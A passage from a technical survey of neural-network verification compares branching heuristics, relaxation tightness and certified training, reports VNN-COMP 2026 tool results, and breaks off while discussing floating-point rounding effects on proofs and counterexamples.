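| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
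| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| Digits | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Compared with BaBSR, DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8 on the deep network but increased it from 33,533 to 52,884 on the wide one. The medians of the two methods are almost the same on every network, so a few hard questions account for most of the difference in the means. BaBSR needed at most one branch on at least half of the questions about the deep network, so the fall from 1,699 to 8 greatly overstates the improvement on a typical question.

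Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference rather than a direct competitor because each of its branching decisions takes more computation and memory. But FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three of them. Choosing splits by looking ahead at their results usually worked better than choosing them from the spurious counterexample.

They also replaced parts of the score to see which ones matter. The next table shows the mean number of branches when DRG-BaB measures each neuron's gap at different points. The version without a point uses the height of the ReLU's triangle instead.

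| Where DRG-BaB measures the gap | Deep network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| At the spurious counterexample | 8 | 52,884 |
| At the centre of the box | 11 | 79,847 |
| At no particular point | 11,385 | 96,097 |

On the deep network, the centre of the box works almost as well as the spurious counterexample, so the counterexample explains very little of the improvement over BaBSR. On the wide network, using the counterexample instead of the centre reduces the number of branches by about a third, but BaBSR does better than either. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the base network, where DRG-BaB had a smaller advantage over BaBSR.

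The choice of coefficients mattered far more. When Li and colleagues replaced the abstraction's coefficients with gradients of the real network, the mean number of branches rose to 310,939 on the deep network and 695,209 on the wide one. A ReLU in the real network that is inactive at the counterexample has zero gradient, so this version gives it no weight, even if the error in its upper line caused the false alarm.

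## Can tighter relaxations remove false alarms without case splitting?

A false alarm comes from the gap between a relaxation and the real network, so a tight enough relaxation would remove it without splitting the problem into cases. In the small network, the triangle relaxation proves the property only for c above 3, although the property is true for every c above 2. Researchers have tried to close such gaps with tighter relaxations and by training networks that existing relaxations describe more accurately.

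### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much verifiers could gain from the best possible relaxation of single neurons, which for a ReLU is the triangle. Fast methods such as CROWN are looser because they keep only one lower line per neuron and approximate the limits on each neuron's input.

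Salman and colleagues did the calculation without these shortcuts. For every hidden neuron, they solved two linear programs over the triangles of all earlier layers, one for the neuron's lowest possible input and one for its highest. They then used these limits in a final linear program for each rival class. They ran the programs in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

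The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. "Known failures" are test images that the network misclassifies or for which an exact solver found an adversarial input. The last three columns give the share of images that each method could not prove robust. The exact solver is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of one hour. The fast method computes bounds without solving linear programs.

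| Training | ε | Known failures | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial inputs | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| With proven bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the first network, the best relaxation closed less than a fifth of the gap between the fast method and the known failures. Some of the remaining gap may be real adversarial inputs that the exact solver did not find in the time allowed. But the exact solver proved robustness for 65.63% of the images and the best relaxation for only 38.41%, so for at least 27% of the images, the network is robust but the relaxation could not prove it.

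Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which the proof succeeds, using ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers with standard or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large. Part of that gap could exist because the attack missed smaller adversarial perturbations. For networks trained with proven bounds, the ratio was below 1.5.

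The barrier applies to any method that encloses each activation function separately, using only a lower and an upper limit on its input, and bounds the margin over the whole perturbation set at once. This includes interval analysis, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. Salman and colleagues prove that it also includes methods that solve the dual problem by searching for the multipliers that give the best lower bound. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't get past the barrier either. α-CROWN can give a better bound than a linear program whose limits are fixed in advance, but in this experiment linear programs had also tightened those limits.

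The barrier does not limit branch and bound, nor does it limit DeepSRGR and Clip-and-Verify, which apply the single-neuron lines again to the part of the box that is still unresolved.

### Relaxing neurons together

In the small network, the triangles miss a connection between the two ReLU inputs, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each can be as high as 2, but they add up to 2·x1, so they can't both be 2. A multi-neuron relaxation uses this fact. It works out which pairs (z1, z2) are possible, cuts that region into pieces on which neither ReLU changes state, and lists the corners of the pieces:

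| z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relaxation allows every weighted average of these five points, a set known as their convex hull. No average can exceed the largest value, so h1 + h2 is at most 2. This bound is exact and proves the property for every c above 2 without a split.

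The joint hull gives a tighter bound only because it excludes pairs of z1 and z2 values that cannot occur. If the relaxation allowed z1 and z2 to take any values between −2 and 2 independently, the joint hull would contain the same points as the two separate triangles, and the bound would still be 3.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of k unstable neurons can have 2^k pieces, so the method does a small amount of case splitting inside one layer and then merges the results. A layer with 300 unstable neurons also has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples to choose from. Practical tools therefore use small groups and only some of the combinations.

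This approach first appeared in the kPoly verifier in 2019, under the name k-ReLU. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), kPoly proved robustness for 506 regions on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, compared with 316 for an earlier verifier, RefineZono. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation by approximating the convex hulls, and verified up to 14% more images than earlier tools on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. Many images still remained unproved.

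One can also get past the barrier with one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the bounds can refer to the separate inputs. In the small network, two such bounds are

h1 ≤ 1 + x2

h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Both hold because x1 is at most 1 and neither right-hand side is ever negative. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, again the exact answer. A neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of such bounds, so a verifier has to pick the few that help.

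### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation begins with an exact description of each ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0.

The equation forces the output to be either 0 or z. Products of variables make the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces each product with a new variable. It then requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, which means that the value they give for the square of any weighted sum of the original variables cannot be negative. This condition connects neurons that the triangles constrain separately.

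Its effect on the small network is easy to calculate. Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

The second square is never negative, so s − x1 is at most √2, and s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, so it proves the property at c = 2.5 but not for c between 2 and 2.41.

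The matrix makes the method slow. A layer of n neurons needs about n² new variables, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of n. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Its method uses semidefinite programming only to improve the constant term in bound propagation's linear bounds, and adds one parameter per layer.

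SDP-CROWN is for perturbations limited by their Euclidean distance from the original input, which form a ball instead of a box. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box to relax the neurons. With n input values, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images and took 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, while β-CROWN and BICCOS, which both split cases, verified 5% and 6%. A better relaxation therefore achieved far more than case splitting here. However, a crude method that multiplies together the most each layer can stretch a distance verified 47.5% almost instantly. Much of SDP-CROWN's advantage therefore comes from not enclosing the ball of allowed perturbations in a box, and the experiment is weak evidence about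 perturbation sets that are already boxes.

### The limit of joint relaxations

The joint hull is exact for the small network because there is only one hidden layer. The margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs, so its lowest value over the hull is at a corner, and every corner is an output the network can really produce. A second hidden layer breaks this argument, as an example from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* shows. On the usual box, let

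u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

m = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

where the second layer uses four more ReLUs to compute the absolute values. The input (−1, −1) gives u1 = 2 and u2 = 0, and (−1, 1) gives u1 = 0 and u2 = 2. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must also include the point halfway between, u1 = u2 = 1, where m is 0. No input produces that point, and the real minimum of m is 1. Relaxing the second layer cannot exclude the point afterwards, so the false alarm remains however many neurons of a layer the relaxation considers together.

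A relaxation that covers all the layers jointly would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. The paper also proves that covering any fixed share of the layers, even 99%, is not enough for some networks. One can take a network on which the relaxation fails and insert layers that only copy their inputs, until no jointly covered group of layers is long enough to connect the two parts that matter. This holds for any amount of computing power, and the researchers checked the proof by computer.

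Multi-neuron relaxations can still reduce the amount of splitting. The same paper considers branch and bound that continues until every bound is exact. It proves that, under the worst order of splits, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Fewer cases may not mean a shorter running time, because each multi-neuron relaxation takes longer to compute. The paper suggests using multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound and states that all existing tools use single-neuron ones, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already combined the two in its MN-BaB verifier.

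### Certified training

Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not matter if training can produce networks on which relaxations are accurate. This is the aim of certified training. Its simplest form, IBP (interval bound propagation), works as follows:

1. For each training image, use interval analysis to compute a lower bound on every margin over the box.
2. Compute the loss as if the network had produced these worst-case margins.
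3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The network learns to classify correctly and to keep its intervals narrow. Training normally begins with a small ε and increases it, because starting with the full ε would make the bounds very loose.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with looser bounds. It cites earlier work that attributes this to a loss that is less smooth and harder to optimise.

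Pure IBP training costs a lot of accuracy, so newer methods combine it with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α·(loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α)·(loss on an adversarial input),

where α is between 0 and 1. The first loss is at least as high as the true worst case and the second is at most as high, so a suitable mixture can come close to it. The mixture does not guarantee anything by itself, but a verifier checks the finished network. SABR, a related method, computes intervals for only a small box around an adversarial input.

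The table compares results for CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a complete verifier also proves robustness. The first four rows are from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, whose own method, AD-CERT, trains the network to imitate one trained on adversarial inputs. The last row gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the networks Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed to VNN-COMP 2026.

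| Method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

At ε = 2/255, standard and certified accuracy have both improved a great deal since IBP. At 8/255, standard accuracy has risen by almost nine points, but certified accuracy has barely changed. The best standard accuracy in the table, 83.54%, is still about 11 points below the 94.78% that Salvatore and colleagues report for a different network with standard training.

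Melis and colleagues make a fairer comparison between two networks of the same design. At ε = 2/255, the network trained on adversarial inputs had a standard accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy of 72.41% under AutoAttack. However, a complete verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network that learned from it was about nine points less accurate on standard inputs and four points less accurate under attack, but the verifier proved robustness for 65.08% of the images. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's standard accuracy was almost 20 points lower.

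Published results for certified training are also somewhat too optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune training settings on the same test images they use for the final evaluation. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Certified training has not made case splitting unnecessary. *CTBENCH* (2024) ran different verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. CROWN-IBP is both a training method and a verifier that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. STAPS and MTL-IBP both mix interval bounds with attacks during training.

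| Training method | Standard accuracy | Proved by intervals | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved with case splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |

Plain intervals prove almost everything that a complete verifier can on the IBP network, but almost nothing on the more accurate STAPS network, where more than half of the certified accuracy depends on case splitting. Kaulen and colleagues list similar figures for an earlier MTL-IBP network, with 51.35% certified by CROWN and 63.24% by a complete verifier. The newer training methods have gained accuracy partly by leaving more work to the verifier.

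A more radical change is to use a different kind of network, such as SortNet, in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the margin at the original image is above 2ε, the image is robust, and no relaxation or splitting is needed. At ε = 8/255, SortNet has a standard accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%, and the latter is higher than that of any ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that ε. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of MTL-IBP.

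### Existence and impossibility theorems

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that the accuracy lost in certified training is avoidable in principle, so the training methods may be at fault. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that plain interval analysis of the network finds the function's lowest and highest values on every box to within δ. The construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices, builds a small network for each and adds the networks together. If an accurate and robust classifier exists, then there is also a network that approximates it and that interval analysis can prove robust, provided the margins are larger than the error.

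Other theorems seem to contradict this. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) considers a set of inputs that all produce the same output, and the smallest box that contains them. It proves that interval analysis cannot rule out that output for some strictly smaller box inside. For a network that computes 1 − |x|, which is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 and positive in between, there must be an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which the output is always positive but interval analysis still allows 0.

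Both theorems are true because the first permits an error of δ. The troublesome interval can extend so close to −1 and 1 that the network's actual minimum on it is less than δ. The error of interval analysis is then small enough for the first theorem to allow, but the analysis is never exact on every interval.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, extend the question of exactness to tighter relaxations. These can be exact for more functions of one input, but with several inputs even the triangle fails on some simple functions. One is the larger of two numbers, which a network can compute as

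max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the exact bound is 1. A joint relaxation gives the exact bound because it also includes the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x2. Rewriting the network cannot make the triangle relaxation exact on every input box.

On a single box, rewriting can work even for plain intervals. In the small network, s = h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so replacing s with

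2 − ReLU(2 − s)

changes nothing on the box. Interval analysis allows s to range from 0 to 4, so ReLU(2 − s) ranges from 0 to 2 and the new expression from 0 to 2, which is exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* uses the same device to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which a joint relaxation is exact. But to add the extra ReLU, one must already know that the limit is 2, which is what the verifier was supposed to find out.

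The existence theorems let us choose the network after seeing the function, or even after seeing the answer. The impossibility theorems either use a network chosen to make a given relaxation fail or require exact bounds on every box. A verifier, however, works on a network that is already trained, and only has to determine whether the margin is positive. These theorems don't establish how often a relaxation will succeed on such networks. The existence theorems also don't guarantee that the network is small enough to use or that training can find it.

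To settle the question in favour of relaxations, someone would have to train a CIFAR-10 network with close to 95% standard accuracy and then prove, without splitting, nearly all the robustness properties that a complete verifier can prove. There would also have to be many such properties, since a network that is hardly ever robust would pass the test trivially. The IBP network in the *CTBENCH* comparison meets the second condition, but its standard accuracy is only 67%. Settling the question the other way would require a theorem showing that any accurate and robust network of practical size leaves a large gap under every relaxation that is fast to compute, and no theorem described here shows this.

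## How many more answers does completeness give in practice?

The theorems about relaxations don't establish how often bounds alone can answer a question about a trained network. The most direct way to find out is to give the same questions to a verifier that splits cases and one that doesn't, then count how many each one answers. The results of VNN-COMP 2026 allow a rough version of this comparison.

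### The rules of the competition

In VNN-COMP, an instance is one question, with a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 robustness questions about two image classifiers. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours, or about 100 seconds per instance for a benchmark of 200. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 tools took part.

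The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines. Each team chooses one of three equally priced machines. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two each have fewer cores and a GPU. Tools get no extra points for speed.

The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so the smallest benchmark, with 12 instances, counts as much as the largest, with 1,080. An incorrect result loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn. On the SoundnessBench problems, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN had 59 correct results and one incorrect one, for 440 points. Vibecheck had 53 correct results and none incorrect, for 530 points.

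The organisers accept a "holds" verdict unless some tool supplies a valid counterexample, so the competition's count of proofs can include verdicts that nobody has proved. SobolBox received credit for 204 "holds" verdicts, although its method does not prove them. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200 questions about vision transformers. The next best tool managed 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points.

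### Proofs and counterexamples in 2026

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 correct answers, or 94% of the regular track. It found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then bound propagation but never splits a case, gave 1,551 correct answers, with 1,007 violations and 544 proofs. It therefore found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

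These totals are unfair to SuperSimple, which entered 17 of the 24 benchmarks and has results for only 16. The table compares the two tools on those 16.

| Benchmark | Questions | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 150 | 121 | 120 | 29 | 29 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 21 | 127 | 126 |
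| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 54 | 47 | 38 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418 | 161 | 662 | 662 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 194 | 194 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 100 | 50 | 31 | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 | 11 | 45 | 0 |
| Seven others | 465 | 380 | 120 | 56 | 50 |
| Total | 2,815 | 1,607 | 544 | 1,087 | 1,007 |

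On shared benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found about three times as many proofs as SuperSimple but only 8% more counterexamples. Of the 80 extra counterexamples, 61 came from the artificial problems in SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench. On the other 14 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 992 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 973.

The two tools find nearly the same counterexamples because α,β-CROWN also starts with an attack. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks of image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, and the attack found every counterexample before splitting began. The paper's own method learns extra constraints during the search, so it could add only proofs, and it did so on all four benchmarks.

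Nearly two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples come from safeNLP, so this benchmark strongly affects the totals. But the gap in proofs does not depend on it. Across the 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple's share of α,β-CROWN's proofs ranges from 0% to 99%, with a median of 28%.

### Other differences between the two tools

The gap comes from hardware as well as splitting. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN ran on one with a GPU, where bound propagation is much faster. SuperSimple may therefore have run out of time on some proofs that need no splitting.

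The choice of questions also puts SuperSimple at a disadvantage. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the α,β-CROWN team removed every question that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple proved none of the rest, though it could have proved some with α-CROWN. Without these two benchmarks, α,β-CROWN has about 2.5 times as many proofs as SuperSimple, instead of 3 times. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, consists of networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs. This makes the bounds looser, and SuperSimple proved 28 properties there, while α,β-CROWN proved 96.

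The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, accounting for 1,006 of the 3,373 instances. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results, all on SAT ReLU, where they outweighed its 65 correct results and left it with a score of zero.

The certified-training results compare the methods on whole test sets, which avoids the problem of selected questions. Case splitting increased the number of proofs by 3% on the IBP network in the *CTBENCH* comparison, but by 23% on the earlier MTL-IBP network and by more than 100% on the STAPS network. Completeness therefore often adds much less than the competition's factor of three, at least for networks trained to be easy to verify.

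### The 2025 results and Vibecheck

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 2,575 answers for α,β-CROWN, of which 1,082 were violations and 1,493 were proofs. The tool gave 589 more answers in 2026, and 489 of those were proofs. But the regular track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the increase doesn't measure progress. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks for comparing results between years.

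ACAS Xu gives a better idea of long-term progress because the networks have stayed the same since 2017. Reluplex needed about ten days to settle 166 questions about them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT (a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List) each settled all 186 of the competition's questions about them, taking under two minutes per question. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Hardware has improved too, but complete verification now takes very little time on networks of this size.

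Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 answers, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and GPU-based branch and bound.

This is strong evidence that a competitive complete verifier no longer takes years to build. However, Bak had a head start from writing the verifier nnenum, and he is one of the competition's organisers. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second with 1,430 points out of a possible 1,600, against α,β-CROWN's 1,567. Vibecheck came closer to α,β-CROWN, with 2,279 points out of 2,400 against 2,344.

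### Verifiers that complement one another

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers to test whether users need only the winning tool, as a ranking can suggest. They used each tool's default settings, as an ordinary user would, whereas competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them.

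They asked 100 robustness questions about each network and allowed an hour for each. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time. The table shows the results for ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 questions in each row. The second row includes the 972 answers that König also reports.

| Networks | Verifiers | Best single verifier | Settled by at least one | Settled by all |
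|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Five on processors | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,913 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five on processors | 915 (Neurify) | 972 | 0 |
| Digits | Three on GPUs | 2,247 (β-CROWN) | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three on GPUs | 2,332 (BaDNB) | 2,364 | 1,048 |

The last column shows how differently the verifiers perform. But the best one in each row settled at least 94% of the questions that any of them settled, so the others added little. König and colleagues also tried running two verifiers for half an hour each instead of one for an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together settled 963 questions, 48 more than Neurify alone. On the digit classifiers, VeriNet and nnenum together settled only 18 more than VeriNet alone.

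They also measured each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of answers that would be lost without it. β-CROWN settled the most digit questions on GPUs, but its share of the total marginal contribution rounds to zero because the other two settled almost all of the same questions. By contrast, BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound verifier, settled only 358 digit questions on CPUs but had more unique answers than VeriNet.

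On the digit classifiers, Marabou did poorly on small boxes (small ε) but matched or beat most of the other processor-based verifiers on large ones.

Some of these differences come from missing software features rather than from the algorithms, since a method that is complete in theory gives no answer if its program cannot load the network. On CIFAR-10, each of the five processor-based verifiers stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 questions, often because it did not support the network's structure. More time would therefore not have settled most of the 1,528 questions that all five left open.

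The ratio of proofs to counterexamples also varied greatly between networks. On GPUs, there were 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples for the digit classifiers, and 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. If a good attack could have found most of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples, as in VNN-COMP, a complete search would add few answers on networks like these.

Because GPUs cost more to rent than ordinary processors, König and colleagues repeated the comparison with the GPU verifiers' time limit cut by a factor of about 47. The GPU verifiers were still the most cost-efficient in many cases.

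### The cost of the remaining answers

α,β-CROWN failed to give a correct answer on 209 instances in the regular track of 2026. Of these, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks: the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and a set of networks with certified training.

Konstantin Kaulen, who also wrote SuperSimple, contributed the last of these benchmarks. He trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%. The timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

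The last column of the table is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, which is the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
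| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy of the two, but it might still be more robust. The verifier left too many images undecided to tell. Kaulen considers complete verification a major bottleneck for certified training, since better training is of little practical use if proving the result takes too much computation.

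The competition used 60 of these questions, 18 of which had timed out in Kaulen's runs. With about six minutes for each question, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple settled 11, all with counterexamples, and no tool found more counterexamples. SuperSimple could not produce any of α,β-CROWN's 27 proofs.

### Competition networks and ordinary use

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that benchmark, which allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. This is impressive for a complete verifier, but 18 properties is a very small sample.

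The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the image-generating networks in the competition have 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and one family of artificial networks has up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split their ranges directly, however large the network is.

Most of the other benchmarks use networks with fewer than ten million parameters. Daggitt (2026) notes in talk slides that even small neural networks have tens of millions. Large language models are far bigger. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16.

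The comparison is even less favourable for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two vision transformers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has more than two million times as many as either. The α,β-CROWN team made the two networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even with ε at just 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

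Other benchmarks also simplify real applications. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels. The verifier checks only the classifier. It proves that the label stays the same throughout a box around several rewordings of a sentence, but another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box.

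The competition also can't measure what share of questions a verifier would settle in ordinary use. The people who propose benchmarks often remove easy questions, and the participants vote on which benchmarks to include, so α,β-CROWN's 94% depends heavily on the selection. A user's own questions could be much easier or harder.

Tuning adds to the uncertainty because competition teams choose their tools' settings, which most users lack the expertise to do. NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, settled 2,637 instances in 2026, about 500 fewer than α,β-CROWN but over 1,000 more than SuperSimple.

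## Do proofs and counterexamples hold on real hardware?

The proof that branch and bound always ends with a correct verdict assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually run both networks and verifiers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds almost every result. Rounding can make a verifier compute a wrong bound. It can also make the deployed network behave differently from the one the verifier analysed, so even an error-free verifier can be wrong about the network in use.

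### How rounding changes an output

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit number has 53. Szász and colleagues give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs 25 digits and rounds to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

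In the small network, suppose c = 2.00000001. The smallest margin is c − 2 = 0.00000001, so the property holds. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2 are about 0.0000002 apart, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds c to exactly 2. At (1, 0) both neurons then output 1 and the computed margin is 0, which counts as a violation. An exact verifier would correctly prove the property for the original network, and an attack on the 32-bit network would correctly find a counterexample, a disagreement caused by rounding rather than abstraction.

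The order of operations can have the same effect. Let c = 2 and take the input (1, 2^−24), whose second value is about 0.00000006. The exact margin there is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first neuron's output rounds to 1 and the second neuron outputs 1 − 2^−24. A program that subtracts the outputs from c one at a time gets a positive margin of 2^−24. A program that adds the outputs first gets a sum that rounds to 2, so its margin is 0. The input is therefore a counterexample for only one of the two programs.

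Users seldom control the order in which the terms of a sum are added. A GPU divides a long sum among many processors, and the way it combines the parts can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. The order may even change between two runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) lists reordered sums, merged operations and scheduling among the reasons deployed systems can give varying outputs.

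### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

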